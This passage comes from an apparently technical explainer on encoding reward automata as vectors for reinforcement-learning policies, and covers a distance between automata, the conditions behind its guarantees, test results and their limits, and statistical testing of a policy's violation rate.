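where the maximum runs over labels, r_A and r_B are the rewards the two automata give for that label, and A′ and B′ are the automata that remain after reading it. "Green, then blue" and "green, then yellow" differ only after green, so they are γ times as far apart as "blue" and "yellow". Two automata for the same task have distance 0.

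An optimally trained encoder provably gives two automata the same vector exactly when they describe the same task. A policy that receives the vectors can then do as well as one that receives the automata themselves. Both results assume that the encoder network is large enough and that its training reaches the optimum, which the training algorithm does not guarantee. The policy must still learn what to do with each vector.

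In their tests, the encoder gave a different vector to each distinct automaton they sampled, including some with 11 to 20 states, although it had trained only on automata with at most 10. Policies also learned better with these vectors than with the group's earlier ones. But the test counted vectors as different if they differed by more than 10⁻⁸, and a policy network might respond almost identically to two vectors that differ so little.

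A user who needs assurance about a particular new formula can test the finished policy. If the formula has a time limit and the policy completes 2,995 independent trials without a violation, the user can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. This works for neural networks too, and the automaton is a good way to check each trial because it detects violations reliably when the labels are right. The result applies only to that formula under the conditions tested.
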